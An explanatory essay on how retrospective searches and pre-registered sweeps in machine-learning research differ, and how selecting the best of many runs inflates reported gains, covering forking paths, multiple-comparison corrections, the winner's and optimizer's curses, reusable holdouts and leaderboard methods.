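# Retrospective design-space studies and pre-registered sweeps in machine-learning research: what each can show and how to read them

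## What the two kinds of study are

Much machine-learning research consists of changing a model, or the way it learns, and keeping the changes that help. Researchers do this in two ways. In a retrospective design-space study, they try many changes without a fixed plan and explain afterwards which ones they kept and why. In a pre-registered sweep, they write down before the first run what they will try, how they will measure it and which result will count as a success. ("Retrospective design-space study" is a descriptive label, not an established term.) Here, a "mechanism" is one proposed change, such as a new layer, loss function, optimizer or schedule, and the design space is the set of all mechanisms and settings that researchers could have tried in a study.

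### One search, told twice

A team might spend three months trying 40 mechanisms on a small language model, a program that learns to predict the next word of a text. Each try takes a training run, in which the model starts from random numbers and adjusts them as it processes a fixed amount of text. The team then measures the loss, a score that is lower when the model predicts better. The loss depends partly on chance, because the starting numbers and the order of the texts are random. A number called the seed fixes these random choices, and repeating a run with only the seed changed shows how much the result varies by chance.

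The team first trains its baseline, the unchanged model used for every comparison, with five seeds. The average loss is 3.200, and two of these runs typically differ by about 0.010, which is the noise floor. Mechanism 17 is a new schedule for the learning rate, a hyperparameter (a setting chosen by researchers rather than learned by the model) that sets how large each adjustment is. The run with Mechanism 17 ends at a loss of 3.178, the best of the forty.

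Suppose the team had no plan. It dropped nine mechanisms after one bad run each. It tried three extra learning rates on mechanism 17, which looked promising, but none on the baseline. In the second month it switched from measuring loss on news articles to measuring it on a mixture of texts, because the news scores fluctuated. Each step was reasonable, and nobody cheated. The resulting paper presents mechanism 17, a gain of 0.022 (about twice the noise floor) and an account of why the schedule should help. It also includes an ablation, in which the team removes parts of the method one at a time to see which produce the gain.

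Statisticians call such choices forking paths. The team would have chosen differently had the data looked different, and this matters even if they ran only one analysis. These choices can change a result substantially. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from forecasting how far a post spreads on social media. With the same data and model specification, a model that predicts whether a post will get at least ten re-posts is right almost 100% of the time, because so few posts get that many. A model that predicts the number of re-posts explains only about 35% of the variation. A researcher who tried both could publish the near-perfect classifier and leave out the other model.

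Now suppose the team plans the same three months in advance. Before the first run, it posts a dated document listing the 40 mechanisms, three learning rates for each mechanism and for the baseline, two seeds per setting, and loss on the mixed texts as the only score. The document also lays down the rule that a mechanism survives if its best setting beats the baseline's best by more than 0.020. This is a sweep, a set of runs that covers listed values of one or more settings. It also has matched tuning, since the baseline gets the same search over its settings as every rival. Say mechanism 17 wins again, by the same 0.022.

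| What a reader may want to know | Written up afterwards | Run from a dated plan |
|---|---|---|
| How many mechanisms the team tried | Only if the team kept count and reported it | 40, in 240 runs |
| How the other 39 did | Often a sentence, or nothing | A result for each, or a visible gap |
| When the team settled on its score | Unknown | Before the first run |
| How hard the team tuned the baseline | Unknown unless reported | Three learning rates, like the rest |
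| Whether the explanation came before the result | Unknown | Only if the plan contains a prediction |
| Whether the gain would survive a new test | Unknown | Unknown |

As the last row shows, a plan gives the reader the number tried, meaning the count of variants, settings and analyses from which the reported result came. Readers need that number to discount the winning result, which still needs discounting even when there is a plan. Mechanism 17 is the best of forty in both versions, and the best of several noisy measurements tends to overstate the true value, an effect known as the winner's curse.

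Forty is a realistic figure. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026), a study of training models to propose better training recipes, draws on a library of 40 reviewed mechanism cards.

Each card lists a hypothesis, the expected effects, the supporting evidence and its valid settings. Model size, training budget, data, seeds and hardware stay the same throughout. The invented team's plan could consist mainly of 40 such cards and a decision rule.

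### Data that picks the winner and data that checks it

The team chose mechanism 17 for its loss on the mixed texts, so that loss is no longer a fair estimate of how good the mechanism is. Hofman and colleagues describe the standard machine-learning routine for this problem. Researchers fit each candidate on a training set, compare the candidates on a validation set, and measure the chosen one on a test set that they use only once. The validation set is a selection set, because its scores determine which candidate the researchers keep. The test set is a held-out set only as long as it plays no part in that choice. If researchers adjust the model because they dislike its test score and then test again, the test set becomes a second selection set.

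Readers therefore can't learn much from the names alone. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) includes a broad sweep in which the researchers set aside 5% of the data. They tell readers much more than most reports of sweeps do, stating that they used this holdout to select configurations and not as an independent final test, that they did not estimate variation across training seeds, and that their best scores on the ARC-AGI puzzles are maxima picked out afterwards.

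### Exploratory and confirmatory work

Exploratory work generates a claim from data, and confirmatory work tests that claim on data that played no part in forming it. In *On "confirmatory" methodological research in statistics and related fields*, Lange, Wilcke and colleagues (2025) extend this distinction from psychology and medicine to research on methods, which bears directly on mechanism 17. They hold that the first evaluation of a new method is almost always exploratory, whatever statistical tests accompany it, because nobody yet knows enough about the method to plan a precise test. Its inventors also prefer it and understand it better than its rivals, and they have often developed it by trial and error on the same datasets that appear in the paper.

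Lange and colleagues also surveyed 115 biostatistics articles from 2023. In 106 of them, the researchers evaluated a method they introduced in the same article. One article contained explicit hypotheses, and no researchers called any part of their work exploratory or confirmatory. *Position: Why We Must Rethink Empirical Research in Machine Learning* (Herrmann, Lange and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues that readers treat most machine-learning experiments as confirmatory when they are exploratory.

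Exploratory studies are as legitimate as confirmatory ones, but they serve a different purpose. An exploratory study should catch whatever might work, even if it raises some false alarms, and a confirmatory study should weed those out. Lange and colleagues treat the two as ends of a continuum, and the team's planned sweep falls somewhere in the middle, since its plan is fixed but includes no claim about any particular mechanism. Whether such a search needs registering at all is disputed. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023), a dialogue between two invented researchers about work on language processing, raises the question of whether the team behind an earlier search should have defined the search space in advance or had no need to because the work was exploratory.

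*Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026), a study of small models that repair their own code, uses a strict procedure for moving from exploration to confirmation. An earlier planned experiment had given a mixed result, while two comparisons outside its plan showed larger effects. Both had p-values of about 0.02 even after correction for all ten possible comparisons (a p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if only chance were at work). The team treated both as leads, though many researchers would have published them as findings. Each lead could have one new pre-registered test with fresh seeds, and could not be tested again if it failed.

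### Registration and the registered report

A pre-registration is a time-stamped record, made before the runs, of what researchers plan to run and measure and how they will draw conclusions. *Preregistering NLP research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) explains the procedure for people who work on language models. Researchers enter their hypotheses, design and analysis plan on a site such as the Open Science Framework or AsPredicted, which time-stamps them. They may depart from the plan later if they report what they changed and why. For a machine-learning experiment, the form would cover the parameter settings, the data and its splits, the score, and the planned analysis.

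Nobody has to approve such a record, but a registered report does require approval. Reviewers judge the plan before the research starts, and the journal then commits to publishing the outcome. The Center for Open Science's *Registered Reports* page gives two minimum requirements. Peer review must take place before anyone has observed the outcomes, and the journal must not revoke its acceptance because of those outcomes. More than 300 journals offer the format. In 2021 van Miltenburg and colleagues knew of no such journals in language processing, though there have been a few pre-registration workshops in machine learning.

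Pre-registration comes from medicine, where researchers set up the first trial registries in the 1960s, mainly to help recruit patients (Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot, 2019, *Registered reports*). The argument that registries could address the problem of unpublished failures came later. Fernández-González (2023), in *Registering transparency*, traces it from John Simes, who showed in 1986 that published chemotherapy trials gave a different picture from registered ones, to a 2004 lawsuit over withheld data on the antidepressant Paxil. In September 2004, an international committee of medical editors decided to consider only trials registered before the first participant enrolled, according to the *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*. Psychology followed after 2011, when Daryl Bem used methods common in the field to produce results that seemed to show people sensing the future. Wiseman and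 Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, date some of the first entries on the Open Science Framework to 2012 and the first registered reports at a psychology journal, *Cortex*, to 2013.

### Fixing the runs, predicting them and testing the winner again

People use "pre-registered" loosely to mean fixing the list of runs in advance, predicting how the runs will come out, or testing the winner on fresh data. A study can do any one of these without the others, and each supports a different conclusion.

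Fixing the list in advance lets readers know how many chances the winner had, and it doesn't require predicting which candidate will win. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), a study of automatically searched reward signals for training agents, locked its protocol in a public code repository on 28 October 2026, before any search run. The protocol froze the list of random candidates, the rule for choosing a winner, and the later tests and seeds. One test, of whether a novelty bonus improves on ordinary training, was registered without a prediction in either direction.

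A correct prediction is evidence of understanding. The invented team could write "number 17 will win, because the baseline's learning rate falls too early" in a dated note, and if that proved correct, it would be some evidence that the team understood the problem, whatever experiments it had chosen to run. Delphi, a family of language models from the Marin project, provides a real example. FriendliAI's *About Delphi* reproduces the project's description of a pre-registered forecast, made from smaller models, that came within 0.2% of the largest model's final loss. The forecast took 300 times less compute than training the largest model. It did not compare rival mechanisms, so there was no winner to test again.

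A fresh test helps show how large a gain is, even when nobody planned for or expected the winner. *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (2026) singled out one harness (the program that steers a language model through its task) after looking at 19 evaluations. That search alone would deserve little trust, but the harness's gain held up on fresh seeds and corrected scores, for one model on one benchmark. Given the new runs, the narrow scope is a much stronger reason for caution than the unplanned choice.

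Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, combine planning and prediction with fresh data. They study language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scores better on a small set of questions. Their exploratory runs used three seeds per configuration. They then fixed a design and five hypotheses in a dated plan before carrying out 336 runs with new seeds and 600 fresh held-out items. One exploratory result, a loss of accuracy on a task of sorting bank customers' queries, did not replicate. The new runs ended 0.6 points below their starting accuracy, with a standard error of 0.7, and only four of eight seeds lost accuracy. Hu and Tang report one lapse in following the plan, which was that they archived the analysis script ten minutes after the start, when 16 of the runs had finished.

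In either version of the story, the most useful addition for mechanism 17 would be a confirmation run, because having a plan does not replace a new test of the already chosen method on fresh seeds or data.

### Why machine learning is not psychology

Repeating an experiment is usually easier in machine learning than in psychology, because a team can rerun it with a new seed instead of recruiting more people. For a small model, measuring the noise floor or confirming a winner may take an afternoon, which removes one common excuse for skipping these checks. Quick runs also make it easy to try many things without reporting them. Bell and Kampman (2021), in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, compare searching over hyperparameters for a desired result to p-hacking, in which psychologists reanalyze their data until they find a result. *Preregistration for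 Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) warns that such searching can become routine and largely invisible when AI agents run the experiments.

Machine-learning teams can easily run new seeds, but they may not be able to get new data as easily. A psychologist usually registers a study before its data exist, whereas machine-learning teams work on shared benchmarks whose contents and past results they already know. Lange and colleagues cite a survey of 103 papers from major machine-learning conferences in which more than 65% used three datasets or fewer. They also cite an analysis of 26,691 papers that found research communities focusing more and more on a limited number of datasets. A time stamp shows that the plan came before the runs, but the benchmark may still have influenced the idea behind the plan.

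Psychologists also tend to fix their statistical model in advance, a habit that suits machine learning poorly. Someone who only wants good predictions has no reason to commit to one type of model before training, and *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling*, a blog post on the protocol of Hofman and colleagues, calls such a commitment potentially "needlessly restrictive". In the protocol's first stage, researchers fix the problem, data, score and baselines before training. In the second, they register the chosen method after validation but before they use the test data. Bell and Kampman suggest registering the tuning procedure instead of the settings it produces.

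Cost also varies far more than in psychology. One variant may take minutes on a single machine, and another may cost millions of dollars. When variants are cheap, a team can register forty mechanisms, run each with several seeds and test the winner again within a week. When they are expensive, even a second seed may exceed the budget, and a forecast from smaller models, like the one for Delphi, may be the only one of these checks the team can afford.

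## How choosing the best result afterwards inflates it

Some of mechanism 17's lead over the other 39 mechanisms is probably luck. With a few assumptions, we can calculate how often a search produces an apparent winner when nothing works, and how much of a winner's measured gain is real.

### Forty chances of a false positive

If none of the forty mechanisms has any effect and the team tests each one against the baseline at the usual 5% level, each has a one-in-twenty chance of passing. If the tests are also independent, the chance that all forty fail is 0.95^40, or about 13%, so the chance of at least one false positive is about 87%. For m tests at level a, that chance is 1 − (1 − a)^m.

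The team's tests aren't quite independent, because they all use the same baseline runs. If those runs happen to go badly, many mechanisms look good at once. This brings the chance of at least one false positive below 87%, but the average number of false positives is still two, so they tend to occur together.

Statisticians have several standard corrections. To see how they differ, suppose the four smallest of the forty p-values are 0.0004, 0.00127, 0.0030 and 0.0045, and the rest are above 0.05.

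| Correction | Rule for 40 tests at 5% | What it controls | Mechanisms kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | Keep p-values of at most 0.05/40 = 0.00125 | The chance of even one false positive | 1 |
| Holm | Compare the smallest p-value with 0.05/40, the next with 0.05/39 and so on, stopping at the first failure | The chance of even one false positive | 2 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | Find the highest rank i whose p-value is at most i × 0.05/40, and keep everything up to that rank | The expected share of false positives among the mechanisms kept | 4 |

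Holm's method never keeps fewer mechanisms than Bonferroni's and gives the same protection, however the tests depend on one another. The usual guarantee for the Benjamini-Hochberg method requires independent tests or a particular kind of positive dependence. Benjamini-Hochberg suits a screening stage, where a few false positives lead only to some extra runs. Holm is the safer choice for a final claim about one mechanism.

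Correcting for multiple comparisons can leave most differences in a ranking statistically insignificant. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, took the ten best entries on the public leaderboard of a photo-rating competition and compared the top one with the other nine on separate data. After a Bonferroni correction, only the entries ranked eighth and ninth differed significantly from the leader.

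All of these corrections depend on the number tried. They only help decide which gains to believe, and don't reduce the reported size of a gain that passes.

### How much of the winner's lead is real

Each mechanism has a true gain, which is the average gain the team would measure with unlimited seeds and test data. The team actually measures the true gain plus noise. Suppose the true gains follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, the noise follows another with standard deviation e, and the team knows the baseline's score exactly. The measured gains then have a standard deviation of √(s² + e²), which is larger than s.

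On average, the best of m measured gains lies k(m) standard deviations above the mean. The multiplier k(m) is 0.56 for two candidates, 1.54 for ten, 1.77 for sixteen and 2.16 for forty. It grows slowly, so going from ten candidates to forty adds less than going from two to ten. (A common shortcut, √(2 ln m), is much too high for small searches. Hu and Tang point out that it gives 1.67 for four candidates, when the right figure is 1.03.)

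The winner's expected lead over the average mechanism is therefore k(m) × √(s² + e²), but only the fraction s²/(s² + e²) of that lead is real. Quality and luck both contribute to the lead, on average in proportion to their variances. Animal breeders use the same rule to predict how much of a selected herd's advantage will pass to its offspring.

Suppose forty mechanisms have true gains that average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.25 percentage points of accuracy. A single run has noise of 0.5 points, which is not unusual when improvements are small.

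| | One seed each | Five seeds each | Twenty seeds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs for the mechanisms | 40 | 200 | 800 |
| Noise in each measured gain | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Winner's measured gain | 1.21 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Real share | 20% | 56% | 83% |
| Winner's true gain | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.49 |

The team reports a gain of 1.21 points when it runs one seed per mechanism, but the mechanism it selects has a true gain of only 0.24. With five seeds per mechanism, it reports a smaller gain but selects a better mechanism. A reader who compared the two papers by their headline numbers would therefore choose the worse mechanism.

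The truly best of the forty mechanisms is worth about 0.54 points on average, and the one-seed search usually misses it. A confirmation run would correct the estimate for the winner but wouldn't find the better mechanism that the team passed over. Running every candidate with more seeds helps with both problems if the noise comes from the seeds, but it helps little if the noise comes from a small test set that all the runs share.

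The model also gives a rough check on mechanism 17. Two baseline runs typically differ by 0.010, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.007 to 0.009 for one run, depending on what "typically" means. The best of forty useless mechanisms would then show a gain of about 0.015 to 0.019. Mechanism 17 showed a gain of 0.022, but it was tried at three extra learning rates, which gave it more chances than the others to score well. Its result is therefore only slightly better than luck would produce.

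The results of real searches don't follow bell curves exactly. When Hu and Tang checked the formula on rewritten instructions for language models, it overstated the real share in settings where a few rewrites were disastrously bad.

### The optimizer's curse and its remedy

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same effect in decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is right on average, the recommended option should be expected to turn out worse than its estimate. In the paper's simplest example, three options are all worth exactly zero and the estimates have a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate then overstates the option's value by 0.85 on average.

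*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reprints the example and gives a short proof that doesn't depend on bell curves. Call the option with the highest estimate A, and the option with the highest true value B. A's estimate is at least as high as B's, and A's true value is no higher than B's. So A's estimate must exceed A's true value by at least as much as B's estimate exceeds B's true value. For B, that difference averages zero, because B's estimate played no part in choosing B. On average, then, A's estimate is at least as high as its true value.

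Smith and Winkler recommend treating estimates with some skepticism and combining them with prior expectations. In the example of the forty mechanisms, this means multiplying each measured gain by its real share, which turns 1.21 into 0.24. This can change the ranking only if the mechanisms had different numbers of seeds. For example, a measured gain of 1.0 from one seed shrinks to 0.20, while a gain of 0.5 averaged over five seeds shrinks to 0.28, so the mechanism with the smaller measured gain is the better choice.

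Ben-Haim objects that somebody has to supply the prior expectations. A team can estimate the variance of the true gains by subtracting the variance of the noise from the variance of all its measured gains. In the one-seed example that is 0.3125 − 0.25, or 0.0625. But with only forty mechanisms this estimate has a standard error of about 0.07, so the team could easily conclude that its mechanisms don't differ at all. Running five seeds per mechanism would reduce the standard error to about 0.025. The calculation also requires the results of all forty mechanisms, so readers can't do it if a paper reports only the winner.

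Another approach, called cross-fitting, is to pick the winner on one part of the data, measure it on another, then swap the parts and average the results. *Valuing Winners* (2026), an econometrics paper, reports that cross-fitting performs best when the options are similar, while methods based on resampling the data often do well when the options differ moderately.

The winner's curse can affect even a single mechanism if the team reports only improvements. Hu and Tang give the example of a change that does harm equal to one standard deviation of the noise. If the noise is 0.5 points, the change lowers the true score by 0.5 points, but about one measurement in six shows a gain, and those gains average roughly 0.26 points. A reader who sees only the gains can't tell that the change is harmful.

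Choosing the best result can inflate it even without noise. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a noiseless case in which a researcher fits a model of how treatments affect an outcome and picks the treatment with the highest prediction. The prediction is close to the best outcome any treatment could achieve, but the chosen treatment achieves nothing. Splitting the data doesn't help, because the model is accurate overall but wrong about the treatment that maximizes its prediction. A team that uses small runs to predict the best setting for a large one takes a similar risk, and would have to run the large model at that setting to check the prediction.

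### Tuning can make the model worse

Hyperparameter tuning is also a search, and researchers often try many settings without counting them. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, generated 1,000 artificial datasets of 64 examples each. On each one, an optimizer adjusted a classifier's settings step by step to reduce the cross-validation error, which is the average error when researchers hold out each part of the data in turn. This error kept falling on average, but the true error, which they could calculate because they had created the data, fell for the first 30 to 40 steps and then rose.

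The problem grew with the number of settings. Cawley and Talbot compared a classifier with one scale for all its inputs to a version with a separate scale for each input. The second version can reproduce the first exactly, so with ideal tuning it would never do worse. Across 13 benchmark datasets, it did significantly better on one and significantly worse on most, even though it usually had the better selection score. On the "heart" dataset, its test error was 22.8%, against 16.7% for the simpler classifier.

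A good selection score must therefore have little noise, because noise reorders the candidates even when the score is right on average. Understating every candidate by the same amount does not change their order.

Cawley and Talbot also tested the seemingly harmless habit of choosing the settings once, using all the data, and only then splitting the data to estimate the error. On all 13 benchmarks, this gave a lower error estimate than tuning afresh inside each split. The difference was often as large as the gap between competing methods, and on the breast cancer data it was 1.2 percentage points.

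Such shortcuts inflate results more for some methods than for others. In a protocol that was then common, researchers tuned on the first five splits of a dataset and used the median settings for all the others. Cawley and Talbot found that this favored one classifier significantly more than a rival on five of the 13 benchmarks. When they used the shortcut for only that classifier, it appeared significantly better than two others that it had practically tied with. The shortcut also hid weaknesses most in the noisiest tuning procedures.

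### Forking paths, p-hacking and HARKing

Forking paths are a hidden form of multiple comparisons. Suppose the team looks at the loss on news articles and on mixed texts, then tests only the score that shows the larger gain. The result will be significant whenever either test would have been. If the mechanism is useless and the two scores are independent, this happens almost 10% of the time instead of 5%. Four such yes-or-no choices create 16 possible analyses, and if these were independent, the false-positive rate would be 56%. Real analyses of the same data overlap, so the true rate would be lower, but nobody can calculate it without knowing what the team would have done with other data.

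Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths* that one scientific hypothesis corresponds to many statistical ones, and that the data help choose between them. They imagine a researcher who expects Democrats to do better on a math problem about health care and Republicans to do better on one about the military. The pattern might appear only among men, which would fit a theory that men are more ideological, or only among women, which could also be explained. The researcher also has to decide how to treat independents and which points on a seven-point scale count as Democrat.

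Gelman and Loken argue that a p-value depends on analyses the researcher never ran, though they acknowledge that criticizing people for such analyses may seem unfair. A p-value compares the observed result with those that chance alone could have produced, so calculating it requires knowing what analysis would have followed each possible dataset. Researchers can settle this with a plan written in advance, but not with a sincere statement that "we only did one test."

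Gelman and Loken apply the argument to Daryl Bem's experiments on sensing the future, in which students did better than chance with erotic pictures but not with others. Bem and colleagues replied that they had predicted this from earlier work. Gelman and Loken accept this account of their motives, but point out that significantly worse results with erotic pictures, or a difference between men and women, would also have fitted the theory.

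In p-hacking, by contrast, the researcher runs the extra analyses. Gelman and Loken came to regret the popularity of the term "p-hacking", since researchers who know they didn't do it may conclude that they have no problem. In machine learning, an experiment log can reveal p-hacking because it records the extra runs, but it doesn't record the analyses a team would have run if the data had been different.

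In 1998 the psychologist Norbert Kerr introduced the term HARKing, short for "hypothesizing after the results are known", for presenting a hypothesis formed after seeing the results as if it had come before them. The team would be HARKing if its paper implied that it had expected mechanism 17 to win because the baseline's learning rate falls too early, when it had thought of this explanation only after the win. The measured gain would still be 0.022, but readers would discount it too little because it would look like a successful prediction.

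### When each result steers the next trial

The standard corrections assume that the team could have listed all its candidates before seeing any data. Blum and Hardt give the usual bound for that case. If k models are fixed in advance and the test set has n examples, the chance that any measured accuracy is off by more than ε is at most 2k × exp(−2ε²n). With 10,000 test examples and 40 models, all the measured accuracies are within 1.9 percentage points of the truth with 95% confidence. The margin grows slowly with the number of models, reaching only 3.0 points for a million.

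But researchers usually choose each mechanism after seeing how the previous ones did, rather than working from such a list. Even if the team took only one yes-or-no answer from each result, its first 40 trials could branch into about a trillion different models. The simplest safe correction covers every model the team might have reached, which widens the margin to 4.0 points. Under this correction, 40 trials chosen one after another need a wider margin than a million chosen in advance, so the number of trials badly understates how much freedom the search had.

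Blum and Hardt describe an attack that shows how large this inflation can be. A contestant who knows nothing about the problem submits many sets of random yes-or-no answers to a competition's leaderboard. About half of them score slightly above 50%, by luck. The contestant keeps those and submits their majority vote, which combines their small advantages into a larger one. With 4,000 hidden answers, 400 random submissions would, by a rough calculation, bring the apparent accuracy to about 57%. That is nine standard errors above chance, but on new data the vote would still be right only half the time.

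Few researchers would do this deliberately, but an automated search that keeps whatever scores well can have the same effect. *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026) derives a bound for comparing two fixed prompts and states that it doesn't extend to the full search, in which earlier scores influence later prompts. The researchers instead tested the search on data it had never used. This is the simplest solution, but each test uses up fresh data.

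#### The reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, developed a way to consult the same held-out set many times. Researchers can do whatever they like with the training set, but can reach the held-out set only through an algorithm called Thresholdout, which works as follows:

1. The researchers submit a question whose answer is an average between 0 and 1, such as a model's accuracy.
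2. The algorithm calculates the average on both the training set and the held-out set.
3. It checks whether the two differ by more than a threshold, such as 0.01, after adding some random noise to the threshold.
4. If they don't, it returns the training average. The researchers learn only that the two sets roughly agree.
5. If they do, it returns the held-out average plus noise, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
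6. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics that hardly depend on any one person's record. Here it keeps the answers from depending much on any one test example, so researchers can't tune a model to the quirks of particular examples. Only questions that expose overfitting count toward the limit, so as long as that limit isn't reached, the total number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set.

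For a small search, the formal guarantee requires far more data than fresh test sets would. With the constants in Dwork and colleagues' main theorem, answering 40 questions to within two percentage points, when up to ten may expose overfitting, requires roughly 300 million held-out examples. Giving each question its own fresh test set would take about 370,000 in total. The algorithm may work well with far less data than the theorem requires, but a team with 40 mechanisms couldn't rely on the proof.

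#### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's own method is simpler because it aims only to keep an accurate record of the best score so far. The organizers of a competition choose a step size, say 0.01. If the best loss on the leaderboard is 0.20 and a new entry gets 0.196, the leaderboard still shows 0.20, because the improvement is smaller than the step. If an entry gets 0.187, the improvement is larger than the step, so the leaderboard shows 0.19, which is the new loss rounded to the nearest multiple of 0.01. The next entry must then get below 0.18 to change the leaderboard.

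Contestants therefore learn nothing from small fluctuations. Only about 100 improvements can fit between a loss of 1 and a loss of 0, which greatly limits how many ways the search can branch. Blum and Hardt prove that the leaderboard's error grows at most with the cube root of log(k)/n for k submissions. Under the ordinary system, which publishes every score almost exactly, the random-vote attack produces an error that grows with the square root of k/n. Halving the Ladder's guaranteed error bound takes about eight times as many examples.

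Choosing the step in advance is difficult, so Blum and Hardt also offer a version that sets it automatically. A new entry must beat the old best by more than the standard error of the difference between them. They call this test a heuristic because it corresponds to a lenient significance level of about 0.15 and doesn't correct for repeated use. It still held up well against the random-vote attack, while the ordinary leaderboard quickly became less accurate.

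The Ladder is less effective against someone with several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the amount of data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. The Ladder also gives no estimate for entries that fail to improve on the best, so it can't show how the other 39 mechanisms did. A research team could adopt the rule informally by ignoring any gain smaller than a margin fixed in advance. Blum and Hardt suggest that many analysts already behave roughly like this, which may be why repeated use of a test set sometimes does less harm than theory predicts.

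### The best score depends on the search budget

A method's best score also depends on how many settings its authors tried. Suppose two methods are identical, and scores across randomly chosen settings have a standard deviation of one percentage point. A team tries 40 settings of the method it invented and three of the baseline. On average, the best of 40 is 2.16 points above the mean and the best of three is 0.85 above, so the new method wins by 1.3 points because of the extra search alone. This is why matched tuning matters. Running more seeds wouldn't remove the difference, because the chosen settings may really be better than the others.

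*Show Your Work* (Dodge et al., 2019) proposes replacing the single best score with a curve of the expected best validation score after trying n settings, for each n. A team that has already tried N settings can plot this curve without new runs. It ranks its N scores from lowest to highest and treats a search of n settings as n random draws from those scores, with replacement. The chance that the score at rank i is the highest drawn is (i/N)^n − ((i − 1)/N)^n. Multiplying each score by its chance and adding the results gives the expected best.

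Such curves can cross, so one method may be better with five trials and another with a hundred. Dodge and colleagues also used the approach to estimate the budgets behind published results. In one case the baselines had too small a budget, and in another they estimated that the search had taken about 18 days of unreported GPU time.

Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) found in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that the estimate tends to be too low and that the usual way of calculating its uncertainty works poorly. The estimate is biased because the formula can draw the same trial more than once. With scores of 80, 82 and 87 and a budget of two, the formula gives 84.6. Averaging the better score in each of the three possible pairs removes the bias and gives 85.3.

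Even a corrected curve describes validation scores, which the winner's curse still inflates. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, argue for measuring how well a tuning procedure with a given budget would do on fresh data, averaged over repetitions of the whole search. Their method, SIREN, starts after the search has ended and the shortlist is fixed. It repeatedly splits a separate pool of questions in two, uses one part to weight the candidates, and measures the weighted result on the other.

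SIREN's guarantee covers a shortlist that already exists, so it doesn't show how much the outcome would vary if the team repeated the search. The weights in the main experiments are also nearly equal. With the setting that Zhang and colleagues use, a candidate that scores ten percentage points higher gets only about 11% more weight. The result is therefore close to an average for the whole shortlist, which they acknowledge can differ from the performance of the one candidate a team would deploy.

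### When choosing the winner does little harm

If the true differences are much larger than the noise, the winner is probably the best mechanism. Suppose the true gains of the forty mechanisms had a standard deviation of two points instead of 0.25, with the noise still at 0.5. The winner would show a gain of 4.45 points, of which 4.19 would be real. Gelman and Loken similarly say that forking paths would matter little in a field with large effects, large samples and precise measurements.

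Smith and Winkler calculated how quickly the overstatement shrinks as the options' true values move apart. They gave three options true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ, with a standard deviation of one for the estimates. When all three true values are equal, the winner's estimate is too high by 0.85 on average. When neighboring options are one standard deviation apart, the analyst picks the right option 73% of the time, but the average overstatement is still 0.54. It falls to 0.21 at two standard deviations and 0.07 at three. The last three overstatement figures come from a correction (Smith and Winkler, 2007), because a simulation error in the original paper had made the overstatement shrink too fast, to only 0.22 at one standard deviation.

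Selection also inflates the best result less when the candidates share their errors. If every mechanism faces the same unusually easy test questions, all the scores rise together and the ranking doesn't change. Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two equally good options whose estimates are each as likely to be too high as too low. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and choosing the higher one overstates its value on average. If the errors are identical, choosing between them adds no bias.

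In Hu and Tang's experiments, rewrites of the same instruction shared roughly half their noise variance. If that were true of the forty mechanisms with one seed each, the winner's measured gain would be about 0.62 points too high instead of 0.97. The shared half still matters for the comparison with the baseline, because a single unlucky baseline run makes all forty gains look larger. Such errors cancel out over many studies, but not within one.

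The photo-rating competition studied by Blum and Hardt had 1,785 valid submissions from 200 teams, yet showed little overfitting. The top 50 entries were highly correlated, apparently because they used related classifiers that failed on roughly the same photos. But similarity reduces the inflation only to the extent that candidates make the same errors. The worst case is forty mechanisms that are equally good but whose results vary independently from run to run, because the winner's lead is then entirely luck.

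## Searches over many mechanisms, analysed afterwards

Even when much of a winner's score is due to luck, the losing runs may show that two mechanisms work only together, or that the result depends on a setting nobody thought important. Some researchers look for such patterns in one team's log, from its first low-compute runs to its last high-compute one. Others compare finished models from many teams, or map how results vary across a whole design space.

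### From many cheap runs to one large one

Most searches narrow the field in stages. A team tries many mechanisms on a small model or for a short time, gives the most promising few more seeds or longer runs, and trains one large model with those that remain. This saves a lot of computing. Giving five seeds to each of forty mechanisms takes 200 runs, while giving one seed to each and four more to the best five takes 60. If the team then ranks the five finalists on their new seeds alone, luck in the first round doesn't affect their ranking.

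The drawback is that the first round discards mechanisms permanently. A mechanism that starts slowly, or helps only in a large model, will look useless in a short run of a small model. Running more seeds can't reveal the mistake, because it only makes the small-model results more precise.

In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy automated the first stage with a program called autoresearch. An AI agent (a language model that can write and run code) edits the code that trains a small language model, runs the new version for a fixed time and checks the score. It keeps the change if the score improves, which *Rehearse* (2026) describes as the usual rule in such loops. Kahn (2026) reports in *‘The Karpathy Loop’* that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped. Karpathy then applied the 20 changes to a larger model and cut its training time by 11%.

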